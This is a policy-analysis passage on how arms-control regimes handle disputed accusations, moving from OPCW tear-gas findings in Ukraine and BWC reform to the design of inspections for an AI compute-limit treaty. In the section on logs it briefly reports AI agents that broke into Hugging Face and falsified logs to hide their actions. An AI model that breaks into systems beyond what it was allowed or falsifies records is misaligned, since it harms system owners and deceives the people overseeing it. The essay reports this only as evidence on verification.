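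Governments can also keep a state they distrust off a council by not electing it. On 24 November 2026, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. It received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Ukraine's foreign minister presented this as a judgement on Russia's use of chemical weapons, though governments may have had other reasons. Russia can still request a challenge inspection, which does not require a Council seat.

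### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state that someone might have used chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General can send a team without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto the inquiry. The UN has no standing inspectors for this work. It keeps lists of experts and laboratories that member states have nominated, and calls on them when a case arises.

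The best-known investigation took place in Syria, which had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack at Khan al-Assal. The UN and Syria then argued over access and which other alleged attacks to include, so the UN team did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team visited the area within days and on 16 September reported clear evidence of sarin. It did not name the attacker because its mandate covered only whether chemical weapons had been used.

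The five-month wait shows how much the mechanism depends on the government that controls the site. Its other main limit is that it covers only alleged use, so it did not apply to Russia's charges in 2022 and gives the Secretary-General no authority to look for biological weapons that a state has developed and stored. Cuba could have asked for an investigation in 1997, although the Secretary-General would have had to decide whether crop pests counted as biological weapons. No Secretary-General appears to have used the mechanism for an alleged biological attack since the General Assembly approved its rules in 1990.

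### Tear gas in the trenches

The OPCW's recent work in Ukraine shows what inspectors can and cannot establish during a war. Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping grenades of CS, a tear gas, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS but bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine requested technical assistance under Article VIII rather than a challenge inspection, so the OPCW came at the accuser's invitation and worked with samples the accuser had collected.

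| OPCW report | Incidents | Samples | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November 2024 | 20 September 2024, near Illinka | One grenade, two of soil | CS in the grenade and the soil beside it |
| 14 February 2025 | 2, 12 and 14 October 2024, near Mariivka and Illinka | Four grenades, three of soil, two of vegetation | CS or related compounds in all four grenades |
| 20 June 2025 | 28 February 2025, near Mariivka | Two grenades, two of soil, two of vegetation, remains of a drone | CS or related compounds in both grenades |

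OPCW (2024) describes the first case. Soldiers heard a drone and then an object hitting the bottom of a trench. One went to look, smelled something pungent and left with watering eyes. Their superiors told them not to touch the object. Two days later, investigators from Ukraine's security service filmed themselves collecting the grenade, stained soil beside it and a control soil sample from about ten metres away.

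The investigators sealed the samples. The OPCW team checked the seals on receipt, put each sample in a second sealed package and sent the samples to the OPCW's own laboratory. Staff there divided the material between two outside laboratories that the Director-General had chosen, which worked separately. The team also interviewed four people, with no one else present except an interpreter. It compared their accounts with the time and location data in the photographs and videos. It also filmed messages on witnesses' phones to check when they had been sent. The team concluded that Ukraine had maintained the chain of custody.

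Some of the evidence was imperfect. In the first case, one of the two laboratories also found a trace of CS in the control soil. The gas may have drifted that far, or someone may have contaminated the sample, but neither would explain the CS inside the grenade. In the second report, some videos had the wrong date because a battery change had reset the camera's clock, so the team checked them against recordings from other cameras (OPCW, 2025). The team could not confirm when a soldier had taken one photograph of a grenade, because it could not verify the file's original data.

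The OPCW also published a correction to that report. The OPCW had originally written that one laboratory found a breakdown product of CS in a soil sample, when the laboratory had found CS itself (OPCW (2025), corrigendum of 21 March). Because the OPCW published these problems, outsiders can judge how much they matter. Neither the Cuban nor the Ukrainian dispute under the BWC produced a comparable independent record.

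But a chain of custody starts only when someone collects the evidence. The first grenade had lain in the trench for almost two days before anyone collected it, and investigators did not collect the samples from 12 and 14 October until the 19th. The laboratories could identify the chemical but not who had put it there.

The OPCW did not try to answer that question. It said its first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin of the toxic chemical", as quoted in the Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons watchdog says banned gas found in Ukraine samples* (2024). The second report did not name the user either, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, Ukraine (2025) said that Russian factories made this type of grenade. That points towards Russia but does not prove who dropped the grenades,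 because soldiers can capture and reuse enemy weapons.

The third case contained the best clue. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), a Ukrainian soldier had intercepted the video from an approaching drone. In it he recognised power lines that crossed the Dnieper between his post and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which was on the bank held by the opposing side. Another soldier fired at the drone, and it came down with two grenades nearby. The account fits a Russian attack well, but it came from soldiers on the accusing side.

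### Russia's replies

Russia rejected the first report the next day. *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia* (2024), an article by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the foreign ministry as saying that the way the evidence was collected had violated the chain of custody. The ministry also complained that the report did not explain where, when or how the OPCW had obtained its evidence. That second complaint was mostly wrong, since the report gives the village, date and hour at which Ukraine collected the samples and describes how the OPCW took custody of them.

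Russia had a better argument in July 2025, after the third report. TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances* pointed out that all the samples came from the Ukrainian side. Russia's mission to the OPCW also argued that technical assistance did not give the OPCW a mandate to investigate. Yet by 10 July Russia had itself requested technical assistance, claiming to have found explosive devices with toxic chemicals in areas it had retaken from Ukrainian forces (TASS). Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the request was for help investigating the use of chemical weapons, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Russia was therefore asking for much the same help that it said the OPCW had no authority to give Ukraine.

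Russia's request has moved slowly. In April 2026 Tarabrin was still discussing arrangements for a visit, and said the OPCW was asking many questions about Russia's material (TASS's *Ukraine's use of chemical weapons, Russia's evidence*). In November the newspaper Izvestia reported that Moscow expected the experts in 2027. Ukraine's first case took 59 days from incident to published report. It is unclear who is responsible for the difference, but a visit to Russia would help show that the OPCW treats both sides alike.

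Ukraine then went further than the OPCW had, blaming Russian forces for the September 2024 incident in a 79-page report released on 17 November 2026. It had investigated the incident with the OPCW's assistance. Its evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which investigators said showed the grenade falling (Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Tarabrin answered that the report was based on a fabricated post from a fake channel that no longer existed, so nobody could confirm or refute it (TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*).

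*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards. That supports the quality of the investigation, but it is not an OPCW finding against Russia. Among Ukraine's supporters, Britain praised the report but still called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). A group of 34 countries and the European Union also wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators through its own procedures (The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent*).

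The laboratory results narrowed the dispute, although they did not persuade Russia. Russia then argued mainly about where the evidence came from and what the OPCW was allowed to do, and less about whether the grenades contained CS. Other governments could concentrate on who had dropped them. But the results covered very little of the alleged campaign, because the OPCW tested samples from only five of the more than 14,000 incidents Ukraine claims since 2022.

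### Proposals to repair Article V

BWC members can improve the consultation procedure without amending the treaty, as they did in 1991. In 2011, when a verification protocol seemed out of reach, Jonathan Tucker argued for strengthening Article V in this way. Better consultation would be easier to agree on than inspections, but the meeting would still depend on what the two sides chose to reveal. UNIDIR's idea of reusing the written comments and second round of replies from 1997 has the same weakness. Those steps improved the record of the Cuban case but did not resolve it.

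States parties could also borrow the ten-day deadline for answers from the Chemical Weapons Convention. This would make it harder for an accused government to delay, but a dishonest accuser could send hundreds of pages and then complain that the reply was incomplete. The deadline would work better if the accuser had to submit a short, numbered list of questions with legible evidence for each.

A stronger remedy would be to revive the Latin American proposal of 1991 for fact-finding inquiries by the Secretary-General, which could also examine suspected development. Governments would worry about exposing military and commercial secrets, though managed access could reduce that risk. Inspectors might also miss a hidden programme and issue a misleading clean report. Supporters of the existing Secretary-General's Mechanism fear that widening it instead would reopen its rules and give Russia a chance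 to weaken it.

Voluntary visits need less agreement. France proposed in 2011 that BWC members review one another's biological work. However, such visits have no formal status, and Russia dismissed the one to the Lugar laboratory for that reason. States parties could meet part of this objection by agreeing beforehand who would select the experts and what access they would need. This would give an innocent state a recognised way to answer an accusation, although a guilty one could still refuse a visit.

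A penalty for abusive accusations would be the hardest change to make fair. If states parties decided by consensus, the accuser could block its own punishment, but a majority might punish an honest government with few allies. An independent panel could avoid both problems, but governments would first have to agree on its members and powers. Requiring an accuser to list its charges before the meeting, and to identify new evidence if it brought them again, would be easier. Even that rule would need consensus at the review conference in 2027, where Russia could block it.

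## How could an agreement on AI withstand accusations made for propaganda?

An agreement that limited the computation used to train AI would be easier to check than the BWC, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, whereas compliance with the BWC depends partly on intentions, which they cannot measure. Governments would lose that advantage if they let an accused state keep inspectors out. A detailed draft agreement from 2025 would let the United States and China keep them out.

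### What exists in late 2026

No binding international limit on developing advanced AI is in force, so there is no procedure for complaints that a country has broken one. The closest thing is a set of talks between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It also announced a separate channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

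The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other.

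Such a channel could prevent some accusations, because a government that quickly admits an accident gives its rival less reason to suspect an attack. But it would not settle a dispute. One government could use it to accuse the other's AI of shutting down a hospital on purpose, and nobody has announced any rules for investigating such an accusation.

### What the proposals say about a suspected breach

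Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a much fuller procedure in a draft treaty in their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations (individual computer calculations). They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

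Under the draft, a government with a concern notifies the accused state, the head of a technical body and an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which the draft allows "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". Once the Council calls for an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

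However, another clause reads: "A challenge inspection requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council." China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Other states would have no such veto, although the draft gives any inspected state a say in choosing the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it.

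The veto would matter most for a suspected secret site, where an accuser would most need an inspection. It would matter less at known data centres, where the draft provides for continuous monitoring.

The draft has no penalty for a government that complains in bad faith. It protects whistleblowers only if they act "in good faith", but it does not require good faith from governments.

This gap is dangerous because the draft also permits force. If a state has "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. To prevent abuse, Scher and colleagues describe these measures as a last resort and forbid states to use them "as a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change" or wider military aims. The attacking state must publish its reasons, and the Council reviews what it did.

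But the state that wants to attack would judge the evidence first. The Council decides by consensus, so a member could presumably block a finding against itself. Russia cited its accusations about Ukrainian laboratories as a reason for war, although the BWC gave it no right to use force. Under this draft, a government in the same position could claim that the treaty authorised its attack.

Other proposals deal mainly with how to catch a cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

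- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Their summary also contains safeguards against leaked secrets, obstacles to innovation and the concentration of power, but not against false accusations by governments. The report has an appendix on ambiguous findings, which are a closely related problem because a dishonest accuser benefits whenever inspectors remain unsure.

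*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, ends its analysis once a violation is detected and leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) leave the response to violations to future work. Scher and colleagues' plan for tracking chips draws on Baker's report and on a 2025 study of verification from the Oxford Martin School, by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

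### China's questions about the H20 chip

Governments already make disputed accusations about AI technology. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, proposed a law that would make Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, build tracking functions into its chips to prevent smuggling to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) gives Foster's proposal as background to the summons.

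The regulator said American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to TRT World (2025). Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

Neither statement settles the question. The proposed law is weak evidence for the charge, since Congress would have less reason to require tracking functions if the chips already had them. But Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the charge.

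China had one advantage over an accuser under the BWC, because it could examine the chips itself. But a laboratory would find it hard to show that a chip contains no hidden function. One possible test is to scan a chip's physical layout and check that it matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

The regulator reasonably asked for an explanation and documents before announcing a finding, and a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But the regulator was part of the accusing government and would also judge the answer, so a neutral observer would have had little reason to trust its conclusion.

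The case also points to a difficulty for any AI agreement. Verification might depend on the functions China was worried about, which let chips report their location or let an outside authority switch them off. Scher and colleagues include remote deactivation among their options. A state could mistake these functions for attempted sabotage, or easily misrepresent them as such. Both sides would need to inspect the design before anyone installed it. Baker and colleagues also suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of these functions for enforcement.

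### How well could a state hide a training run?

Evidence in a dispute about AI is better than in most disputes about biology, because a government cannot grow chips as it can grow microbes. It has to make or buy them, then house, power and cool them. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the limit they propose, and how hard the clusters would be to find. They measure a cluster's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips it is equivalent to.

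| Size in H100 chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | How easy to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | May become quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | About 2 years | Likely to be difficult |

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts, not including cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings and power lines of such a site, and often its heat. Sales records can show who bought the chips. Construction workers, technicians and researchers also know about the site, and any of them might disclose it.

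Inspections and records can help an innocent state answer a false accusation. Suppose an accuser claims that a building contains 10,000 chips. If the building is really an aluminium smelter, which can use as much electricity, a single visit could show that. If it is a known data centre, the owner can produce its chip register, electricity bills and a log of its work. Inspectors can then rerun some of that work to check the log.

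A numerical limit also removes much of the need to argue about purpose. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, unauthorised work that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would not have to guess what the operators intended, as they would with a collection of anthrax strains. A harmless project could also breach this rule, so the draft lets the technical body approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

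It may still be hard to establish what a data centre was used for, because the same chips in the same building can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Training generally needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does. Inspectors can check for fast connections, but finding them does not prove that anyone used them for a forbidden run. The finished model is a file, which the operators can copy elsewhere and delete from the site. Once the chips are being used for other work, the main evidence left may be the log.

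Logs are reliable only if whoever keeps them is honest. VOA, citing Reuters, describes an incident in which nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A government that controlled its own data centre would have a far better opportunity to falsify its logs. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need tests to detect programs written to fool inspectors who rerun a sample of the work.

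The estimates of how easily data centres can be found may also be too optimistic. The claim that outsiders can detect a site of 10,000 chips is based on a single analysis, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records would miss many chips.

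Verification may get harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If that continued for three years, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370, which would be much easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that verification would become much harder if developers learned to spread training across many distant sites. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, but compliance with that restriction would be harder to check than the number of chips.

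An accused state can disprove a charge about one named site much more easily than a charge that it has a secret site somewhere. Someone who wants an accusation to last will therefore prefer the vaguer charge.

### One accusation under rules like the BWC's

If an AI agreement set a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, State A might accuse State B of exceeding it at a data centre with 10,000 chips. A might publish satellite images that show unusual heat, along with an internal memo that it says came from an employee. B might reply that the site was serving ordinary customers and that the memo is a forgery.

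Suppose first that the agreement has procedures like those of the BWC. A requests a consultative meeting, which can take up to 60 days to open. In 60 days the chips could perform about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly 50 times the limit, so a guilty state could finish the run, copy the model and rewrite the logs before the meeting opened.

At the meeting, A shows its images again. B offers a summary of its electricity use but will not hand over the logs, because they contain customers' secrets. B's allies accept the explanation, A's allies reject it, and many other governments say nothing. The meeting ends without consensus, and B or an ally may be able to veto a Security Council investigation.

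As in the Cuban and Ukrainian disputes, the result is the same whether or not the charge is true.

### The same accusation under stronger rules

An agreement on AI could have six rules that the BWC lacks. Some come from existing treaties or AI proposals, but their combination and several details are inferences from the Cuban and Ukrainian disputes.

| Rule | What it would do | Where it comes from |
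| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing inspectorate | Collect evidence with its own staff and equipment | Scher and colleagues propose a technical body. Keeping both parties to the dispute out of the inspection is an inference from the BWC |
| Evidence threshold | Make the accuser name a site, a date and a suspected breach, with original evidence | Scher and colleagues require "credible information". The more exact test is an inference |
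| Vote needed to stop an inquiry | Let an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the council object, without A or B voting | The Chemical Weapons Convention. Applying it to AI is an inference |
| Managed access | Let inspectors test the claim while B shields unrelated secrets | The Chemical Weapons Convention, with similar protections in the AI proposals |
| Published finding | Give every government the same account of the results and their limits | Chemical inspectors' practice in Ukraine. Scher and colleagues' draft sends inspection results to the Council |
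| No repeated charge without new evidence | Stop A from presenting the same file again as a new case | An inference from Russia's conduct since 2022 |

A sends the inspectorate its images and the original file of the memo. The inspectors have 24 hours to decide whether this evidence, if genuine, would give a reasonable person grounds to suspect a breach. They do not have to decide whether B is guilty. They also order B to preserve its logs and leave the chips in place.

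The council then has 12 hours to stop the inquiry. B's friends object, but they do not have the three quarters of the votes needed to stop it. B must open the site within another 24 hours, so the inspectors arrive about two and a half days after the complaint. Even that is too slow to stop a run on 10,000 chips, which could reach the limit in little more than a day, but it leaves B much less time to invent a consistent story.

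The inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with B's register. They read the electricity meters, interview technicians in private and check whether the connections between the chips were fast enough for training. To protect B's customers, they rerun samples of the logged work inside the site, on a small group of computers that both sides have examined beforehand, and take only the results away.

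The inspectors might still be unable to settle the accusation. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. If the logs account for 95% of them, the missing 5% is about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is above the limit. The inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the site's capacity to rule out a forbidden run by this method alone. Some of the missing operations might be idle time, which the electricity readings could help to show.

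Suppose the inspectors account for 98%. The remaining 2% is about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, too few for a forbidden run on its own. The inspectors publish this calculation and state that they found no sign of a breach at the site during those 30 days. Their findings answer A's charge, though they do not clear B of every possible violation.

If A was right, the inspectors might instead find a large amount of computation that B cannot explain, logs that do not match the electricity readings, and a technician who remembers the run. They report those facts and how confident they are in each. The council, rather than the inspectors, decides what to do about them.

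A may then claim that B moved the work to another site, but it needs evidence about the new site. A's government can still repeat the old charge on television, since no treaty could easily prevent that. Other governments would at least have a report to compare the charge with.

A rule against repeating accusations should allow a case to be reopened if there is a new witness, a newly found log or a better way of analysing the old data. The inspectorate should decide what counts as new, because the accusing state would call almost anything new and the accused state almost nothing.

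### Could the inspectors be spies?

Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. The danger is greater than at most laboratories, because a trained model may have been very expensive to produce and someone could carry it away on a drive. One country might invent an accusation just to get its own experts into another's best data centre.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that representatives of certain member countries could staff the technical body. If those countries include one side of a dispute, the other side will have good grounds to object to its inspectors. Inspectors from countries outside the dispute would be less open to this objection, though they may still have ties to one side. Few countries also have many people who understand the largest AI systems.

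B should be able to reject inspectors, but only when the inspectorate draws up its list each year. If B could wait until it was accused, it could delay the inspection by rejecting one team after another. Scher and colleagues also forbid inspectors at monitored training runs from taking away data or storage devices, and the same rule would suit a challenge inspection.

These measures reduce the risk of spying but do not remove it. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the devices that would analyse data without revealing it. For now, protecting B's secrets better would often make the finding less certain.

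Frequent inspections could also become harassment. Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which is sensible when the Council must approve each one. But if inspections went ahead by default, one of B's friends could use up the 20 visits with harmless requests and leave none for a serious charge. The inspectorate could prevent this by reserving some visits for the cases with the strongest evidence.

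### Would penalties silence honest accusers?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. If the possible breach is serious, that is easily high enough to justify an inspection. But if every accuser lost its right to complain when inspectors found no breach, this government would have at least a 70% chance of losing that right by speaking up, assuming the inspectors never accused an innocent state. Small countries would probably fall silent first, because they have the least intelligence of their own.

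A safer rule would follow the test-ban treaty and punish only abuse, such as knowingly submitting false evidence or repeatedly ignoring the requirement to bring something new. The inspectorate could investigate the facts, and a panel of judges from neutral countries could decide the penalty. The penalty could be modest, such as requiring another government to support the offending state's complaints for a year, so that a true warning could still reach the inspectors.

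A penalty for knowingly false accusations would catch few offenders, because governments can make a false charge while believing part of it, and investigators will seldom obtain the internal documents that prove what officials knew. Requiring a minimum level of evidence and publishing the investigators' findings would probably discourage bad faith more than any penalty, because both make a weak accusation less useful as propaganda.

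### What if someone forges the evidence?

A could fake the memo and alter the satellite images, and AI tools make both easier. If the inspectorate accepted them as proof, its official finding would be based on A's forgeries.

The agreement could reduce this danger by allowing an inquiry to open on the accuser's evidence but requiring any finding to rest on material the inspectors had collected or independently confirmed. In the scenario, they would buy their own satellite images, ask A for the original files with a record of who had handled them, and try to speak to the supposed employee. A good forgery might still cause an unnecessary inspection.

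The rule could exclude genuine evidence. An employee who smuggles out a real document may have no proof of where it came from, and A may refuse to identify a source whom B would imprison. The inspectors could interview such a person in secret and treat the account as a lead. Scher and colleagues also propose offering whistleblowers asylum and protecting their identities.

Planted evidence would be a harder problem. A might break into B's computers and leave a log of a training run that never took place. A log alone should never be enough for a finding. Electricity readings, network records and staff interviews would all have to agree with it, and a hacker would find it difficult to fake all of them. The same requirement would make it harder for a guilty B to clear itself with a false log.

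### What if a great power ignores the finding?

The accused country might be the United States or China. It could refuse to admit the inspectors, or let them in and then call their report a fabrication. Russia has dismissed unwelcome findings about chemical weapons as fabrications.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council could respond to a breach by demanding more monitoring, ordering a state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But it would first have to agree that a breach had happened, and B would sit on the Council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft's structure reflects the power of these two countries, whose membership any AI agreement would need. Applying the same rule to every state might therefore drive them away.

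The agreement could still attach consequences to a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest defining refusal as a violation in its own right, and say that others could presume it hides a real breach. Treating refusal as a violation is fair if the inspectors are independent and B's secrets are properly protected. But refusal alone is not enough evidence to presume guilt, because an innocent great power might refuse out of pride or fear of spying.

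Some consequences could also take effect without a new vote. For example, members could agree in advance to stop sending AI chips to any state that refused an inspection, until it admitted the inspectors. This might work because a few companies dominate the production of the most advanced chips. But it would hurt China less as its own chip industry grew, and the United States could press suppliers to ignore the rule. An accuser might also seek an inspection in the hope that its rival would refuse and lose its chip supply, which is another reason why the inspectorate should control the evidence threshold.

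No voting rule can force a great power to obey. If B defied the inspectors, A and the other members would have to decide whether to keep complying with the limit themselves. A reliable report would at least give them something other than A's word to base that decision on.
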